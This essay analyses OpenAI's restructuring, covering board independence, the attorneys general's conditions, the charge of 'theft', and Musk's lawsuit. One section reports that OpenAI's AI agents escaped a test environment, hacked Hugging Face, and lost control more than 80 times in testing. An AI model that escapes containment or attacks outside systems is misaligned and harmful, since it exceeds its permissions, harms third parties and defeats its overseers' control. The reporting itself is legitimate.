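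The overlap between the boards makes his worry more serious. When the deal closed, nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the PBC's, so the people who are supposed to overrule the PBC would mostly be overruling themselves. California's remedy was annual training, given partly by the PBC's own chief compliance officer, in the duties they owe to each board.

### The first year

OpenAI met the board condition about seven weeks before the deadline. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, to its board. He also joined the safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

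It is debatable whether Christiano's appointment satisfies California's exact wording. The memorandum called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had described this as an existing director moving to that role, which would have reduced the number of people on both boards. Adding Christiano, a newcomer, did not reduce that number. Delaware requires only two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and his appointment clearly meets that requirement.

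Even the deal's critics say the condition is met, though "just barely". Their *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard published for the first anniversary, reports that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. Two of the nine, the bank heads David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined both boards in July, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

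The scorecard also questions the directors' independence. About two months after the deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares. The memorandum requires most PBC directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board judge whether a director's outside interests are a problem. Some of the scorecard's other charges are weaker. For instance, it faults the nonprofit for not staffing its safety committee, which it says the memorandum requires. The memorandum does not require this, though the nonprofit does have the right to ask the PBC for staff.

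The hardest test of the safety terms came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety committee's power to halt a release was little use because these were experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee also oversees development, but according to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days afterward. If so, the committee, which is made up of outside directors, couldn't have stopped the attack.

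Christiano joined two months later. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior and results they could verify themselves.

Jennings had warned in 2025 that she would take legal action if OpenAI failed to act in the public interest. It is unclear whether Delaware has since used any of the powers it secured. California has gone to court, but on other grounds. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026, and on November 16 he sued both the PBC and the nonprofit. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. The statutes listed on the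 cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* deal with unfair competition and public nuisance. They apply to any business, so Bonta could have used them even if the 2025 deal had never happened.

In the suit, Bonta is asking for civil penalties that could come out of the nonprofit's charitable assets, which he is responsible for protecting. His complaint also includes, word for word, the warning about loss of control from Christiano's statement.

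Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He alleges that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. Under the memorandum, the PBC's senior managers were supposed to be available to meet Bonta's staff every quarter and keep them informed about its operations. If Bonta's account is right, that arrangement failed in its first year to get him the information he needed.

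## Is "theft" a fair description?

"Theft" could mean a crime, a breach of charity law or a moral wrong, and the case for each is different. Mowshowitz does not seem to want anyone prosecuted. In October 2025, when he considered what would follow the deal, he wondered who would sue.

Theft, as a crime, means taking property without the owner's consent. The owner here was the nonprofit, whose directors voted unanimously for the exchange, and two attorneys general reviewed the exchange before it took place. A prosecutor would have to prove both that this consent was invalid and that somebody acted dishonestly, and no public evidence comes close to proving that.

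A breach of charity law is easier to show than theft, because directors can commit one by accepting too low a price, even if they mean well. Under the nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation, which Wiblin read aloud in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and must never benefit a private person. The nonprofit can still sell its property at fair value, so the legal question is mostly whether the price was fair and whether the directors who accepted it were loyal to the charity.

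The moral charge is that investors and staff took what OpenAI had promised to the public. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, had written that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Breaking such a promise can be wrong even if no court would enforce it.

Mowshowitz's argument requires only that the restructuring was theft in a moral sense. For that to be true, the nonprofit must have received too little, and the people who agreed on its behalf must not really have been acting for it. But he sometimes goes further. He has treated the first plan as illegal, and in October 2025 he counted "changing the corporate structure without permission" as part of the theft, which is odd because two attorneys general had just agreed not to oppose the deal.

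Mowshowitz writes elsewhere that, whether or not you call it theft, no charity has ever transferred more of the public's value to private interests. That could be true even if the charity had freely agreed to a terrible bargain. To call it theft, he also has to show that the charity's consent wasn't genuine.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought the word "theft" would only confuse people, because it sounds as if OpenAI had stolen from itself. Another replied that a nonprofit's money is much closer to public property. The second reader is also right about the law, since the nonprofit and the business are separate entities.

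It is less clear how much the public lost. Wiblin thought it had been unrealistic for some time to expect the nonprofit to share out the profits of AGI. He expected governments to do that through taxes, and doubted that people should want to depend on OpenAI's charity to pay their bills. If he is right, Brockman's promise was worth less to an ordinary person than it sounds. But the nonprofit could still have spent the money on its mission.

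### Aren't other AI companies structured this way?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that the new structure was not unusual. In September 2024 Mowshowitz had called the news about OpenAI the strongest closing argument he could imagine for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Others said OpenAI's mask was coming off. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional's *The OpenAI Pastiche Edition* that Anthropic and Musk's company xAI were already PBCs. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic had made safety a selling point, so the structure hardly proved that a company didn't care about safety. Ball also thought the change should make people a bit less worried, because corporate governance law is much better developed than nonprofit governance law.

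Ball wrote before OpenAI had published any terms and was arguing about safety, so he doesn't address whether the nonprofit got a fair price. His legal point looks stronger now than it did then. Whitmer explained to Wiblin that shareholders who together own 2 percent of a PBC can sue its directors on the company's behalf. OpenAI's certificate now puts the mission first on safety questions, which would give them clearer grounds to sue. At a valuation of $500 billion they would need $10 billion of stock, but if OpenAI goes public, $2 million would be enough. Few people outside the attorneys general's offices could have held the old nonprofit's directors to account. Wiblin doubted, however, that a judge could say what reasonable AI safety looks like before something had gone badly wrong.

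Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, made the comparison more sarcastically after the deal closed. He tweeted that OpenAI now had "the same greedy corporate structure" as Patagonia, Anthropic, Coursera and Change.org. Mowshowitz went through the list:

- At Patagonia, the clothing company, a nonprofit holds 98 percent of the shares and a trust holds the other 2 percent, along with all the votes. The founding family keeps control, and all the profits go to charitable causes.
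- A nonprofit owns 100 percent of Change.org, the petition site.
- Coursera, which sells online courses, seemed to him an ordinary company of this type.
- Anthropic is a PBC with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to protect its mission. Mowshowitz accepted that one could argue about how different this is from OpenAI's arrangement.

Two of McLaughlin's four examples give nearly all the profits to charity, while OpenAI gives 26 percent. The other two are fairer comparisons, but they don't show whether OpenAI paid its nonprofit fairly. No charity had a claim on most of Anthropic's future profits, so none could lose such a claim when Anthropic sold shares. OpenAI could have ended up with the same structure as Anthropic and still have underpaid its nonprofit in the restructuring.

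Another Twitter user told McLaughlin that people were worried about the nonprofit's low share. McLaughlin answered that its stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic. A third user, Tyler Johnson, said that by OpenAI's own account the stake should have been worth about three Anthropics. This goes too far in the other direction, because three Anthropics would have been worth at least $390 billion, more than three quarters of OpenAI. That would have left very little for the investors and employees whose capped claims came first.

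### Did OpenAI have to lift the caps?

OpenAI's main defense is that it needed capital. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that without the restructuring, OpenAI would have been "a walking dead" that no normal investor would go near, and the whole company would have been worth less than 26 percent of the converted one.

The 26 percent stake came to $130 billion, so the reader is claiming that OpenAI with its caps was worth less than that. In October 2024, with the caps still in place, investors valued it at $157 billion. But they had a right to their money back if the conversion failed, so we can't tell what they would have paid for a company that would stay capped.

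Defending the deal doesn't require such a dramatic collapse. The nonprofit gained if its old claim was worth less than $130 billion, and in the simplified model used earlier, that depends on how risky OpenAI was. If OpenAI was certain to make its profits, the nonprofit gained as long as the capped company was worth less than $402 billion. If OpenAI was a long shot at $5 trillion, that threshold drops to about $137 billion. People who see OpenAI as a fairly safe business should therefore find the deal much easier to defend than people who see it as a bet on AGI, which is how OpenAI had described itself for years.

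Even if new investors needed uncapped shares, Mowshowitz saw no reason to lift the caps on past investors' shares too and give them, Microsoft included, hundreds of billions of dollars "in exchange for nothing". That phrase is unfair, because Microsoft agreed to the conversion and made other concessions in return. Mowshowitz himself says OpenAI may have already let itself be put in a "stranglehold" and had no choice. In that case, lifting the cap was part of what OpenAI paid for Microsoft's consent. Every shareholder benefited from that consent, but the nonprofit bore the cost of lifting the cap, because it had been next in line for the money. This seems to me a better complaint than the one about fundraising, and Microsoft's concessions don't resolve it.

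He also mocked the idea that investors might demand refunds, arguing that someone who had bought in at a valuation under $200 billion would not want their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. But the $500 billion valuation assumed that the conversion would happen. If it had failed, the valuation would presumably have fallen, and refunds would have become attractive when OpenAI could least afford to pay them.

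Whitmer was more cautious. He said OpenAI hadn't seemed to have much trouble attracting money or talent under the old structure, but he didn't have the information to judge whether the structure was starting to get in the way. In OpenAI's defense, Wiblin suggested that a board that trusted its own safety committee more than its rivals' might give up some claims on AGI to keep OpenAI competitive, though he didn't fully accept this argument himself. Whitmer found the trade reasonable if OpenAI really was the more responsible company, but he objected that its mission was to make sure AGI is safe and benefits everyone, which doesn't require OpenAI to build it first.

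### One of the richest charities in the world

Altman pointed out that the nonprofit could become the best-resourced in the world. On paper, it was already the wealthiest foundation in the United States when the deal closed. It had $130 billion, compared with $86 billion at the Gates Foundation, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

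The nonprofit did extremely well measured from its beginning. Its stake was worth roughly 950 times the cash that donors had given by 2019, while the cap had limited even the earliest investors to 100 times their money. Mowshowitz concedes that the nonprofit's record looks better over its whole life, but he argues that what it kept does not excuse taking the rest. I think he is right, because someone whose house has risen from $100,000 to $1 million still has a grievance if the family lawyer sells it to a friend for $500,000.

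A funding round in early 2026 has since raised the stake's value to over $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. By May, investors valued the company at $852 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. A 26 percent stake would be worth $222 billion at that valuation, so new investors have probably diluted the nonprofit's share to somewhat less than 26 percent.

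The growth vindicates the deal only if the deal caused a good part of it. Under the old terms, good news about OpenAI's prospects would also have raised the value of the nonprofit's claim, probably by more. OpenAI would answer that investors would never have put in the money on those terms, which returns to the dispute about capital.

The nonprofit has spent little of this wealth so far. Its earlier program was worth only $50 million. In spring 2026 it was promising at least $1 billion over the following year, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that checks its entries automatically. Though large for almost any other charity, that sum is about half a percent of the nonprofit's stake, and at that rate the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfill. A new foundation that mostly owns private shares has good reasons to start slowly. But Taylor had defended the deal by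 saying it would provide major resources before AGI arrives, and OpenAI expects AGI much sooner than 25 years from now.

Mowshowitz's readers also disagreed about how the money should be spent. He had called health research a good cause outside the mission. One reader answered that curing disease is one of the main ways AGI is supposed to benefit humanity, and that people are dying now. Another thought that companies would pay for medical AI anyway because it will be profitable, while few other funders were offering $25 billion to make future AI safer. The second reader has the better argument about where a charity's money would make the most difference, but the first is right that health fits the wording of the mission.

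### Who agreed to it?

If the nonprofit really consented, the deal may have been a bad one, but it's hard to see how it was theft. As evidence of consent, OpenAI can cite the board's unanimous vote and the decision of two attorneys general not to object. Whether "theft" is a fair description then depends on how independent the board members and attorneys general were.

Wiblin discussed the directors' outside interests with Whitmer. Altman had stakes in many businesses that trade with OpenAI. Taylor, the chair, ran an AI startup that sells services built on models from OpenAI and other developers. Adebayo Ogunlesi had much of his wealth invested in energy, which AI companies buy in huge amounts. D'Angelo's company was a major OpenAI customer. Fidji Simo had left the board to take a senior job at OpenAI.

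Wiblin didn't think all of these ties were disqualifying, since it would be hard to find qualified directors in the technology industry with no exposure to OpenAI. The ties also don't reliably predict how someone will vote. D'Angelo was already a customer in 2023, and he seems to have voted to fire Altman anyway. Whitmer said that boards usually deal with conflicts by disclosing them and having directors step aside from particular decisions, and he thought the attorneys general had probably viewed OpenAI's conflicts the same way. He considered this approach inadequate for such an unusual charity. Neither he nor Wiblin knew whether any director had stepped aside from the restructuring vote.

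The directors' unanimity is weak evidence of a fair price, because several of them could expect to benefit if OpenAI's business grew faster. That falls well short of showing that they sold out the charity.

The attorneys general had no such interests, but they faced pressure. When asked why they hadn't pushed harder, Whitmer mentioned that they are elected officials who were negotiating with perhaps the most valuable private company in history. Press reports had also suggested that California officials took seriously an implied threat that OpenAI would leave the state. Altman tweeted that he had made no such threat, and Mowshowitz responded that nobody at this level needs to make one explicitly.

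Mowshowitz's readers argued about how much blame the officials deserved. One wanted a campaign to make sure history remembers the names of those who let the restructuring happen, including Jennings and the board members. Another thought the attorneys general had enabled a huge theft and left humanity less safe than they could have, but had also done more than most well-informed people expected in an area they probably didn't know well. To this reader, Jennings also seemed less open to corporate pressure than most people in her job. The reader was harder on the directors, because they were directly responsible for the charity and compared badly with other nonprofit directors. But the reader saw a case for some social penalty even for officials who behave better than average, because it might improve how future officials behave.

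I find the distinction between attorneys general and directors persuasive. An attorney general may settle because she doubts she would win. A director has to decide whether the deal is good for the charity, and can reject it without proving anything in court.

### A bad deal compared with what?

Whitmer's view is between OpenAI's and Mowshowitz's. The 80,000 Hours summary of his interview contrasts the final deal with the "flagrant misappropriation" of the December 2024 plan. He thought the outcome was easy to call a great deal compared with that plan, harder to call one compared with OpenAI's previous structure, and easy to call a bad deal compared with "what OpenAI should have been".

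Much of the disagreement about theft comes from this choice of baseline. A listener wrote to Wiblin that the nonprofit's control had been a fiction for years, so a narrower power that everyone had deliberately agreed to might work better. Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction". He also raised the cynical possibility that OpenAI had made an extreme opening offer so that its critics would later celebrate a compromise, though he didn't claim to know this. Mowshowitz thought much of the press had fallen for this tactic when it reported the deal as a win for the nonprofit.

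A charge of theft should be judged against what the nonprofit was legally entitled to just before the deal. OpenAI had no right to carry out the December plan, so abandoning it did not compensate anyone. The listener's argument is stronger on control than on money. A board that never uses its powers may lose little by giving some of them up, but the residual claim would have paid out under its terms even if the directors lacked courage.

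Whitmer's main regret was that the nonprofit would no longer have exclusive control of AGI once OpenAI built it, which he and his co-authors had called a "poignant loss." In his view, the whole point of OpenAI had been to keep AGI out of the hands of a profit-driven company. How much this matters depends on how AGI arrives. The loss is enormous if AGI arrives suddenly and transforms the economy, but if it spreads gradually as a product that people buy, the nonprofit may never have needed to step in. Whitmer thought a sudden arrival likely enough that the loss pained him.

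He also believed the restructuring violated the charitable mission. In 2019 OpenAI had allowed profits only as a means of serving the mission, and he thought the restructuring made them partly an end in themselves. So he agreed with Mowshowitz that the public lost something it had a right to. But he gave much more weight to what the attorneys general won back, and he focused mostly on whether the board would use it.

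### Musk's lawsuit

Musk took the charge of theft to court. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The damages were to go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

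OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said that Musk had known this, had failed to get control of the company, and was now trying to hurt a competitor. Its lawyers also argued that he had attached no conditions to his donations, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

The verdict form covered only whether Musk had sued in time, so the jury never decided who was right. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors agreed in less than two hours that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He sued in 2024, but the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI,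 jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

Both sides then claimed too much. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told reporters that the jurors had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance", but they had found only that it was filed too late. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling would set a precedent for looting charities.

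Mowshowitz had described the lawsuit as the last major obstacle to the deal, so its failure matters in practice, but it is very weak evidence for or against his argument. Musk's grievance went back to the creation of the for-profit business. Mowshowitz objects to the price of the October 2025 deal, in which the nonprofit gave up a claim it had only because that business existed. A jury could have agreed with Musk about the earlier events without thinking $130 billion was too low.

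Brockman testified at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, nearly a quarter of what the nonprofit had received at closing. This doesn't prove that he took anything improperly, because employees had always been entitled to a capped return. But Brockman, who had promised to give back "all but a fraction," is among those who gained when the cap was removed.

It is hard to see who else would ask a judge to rule on the price. Whitmer thought shareholders could challenge what the PBC does from now on, but he wasn't sure they could challenge the restructuring itself. They also have little reason to want the nonprofit to own more of the company. A court may never decide whether the nonprofit got a fair price unless one of the attorneys general reopens the matter or Musk wins his appeal.
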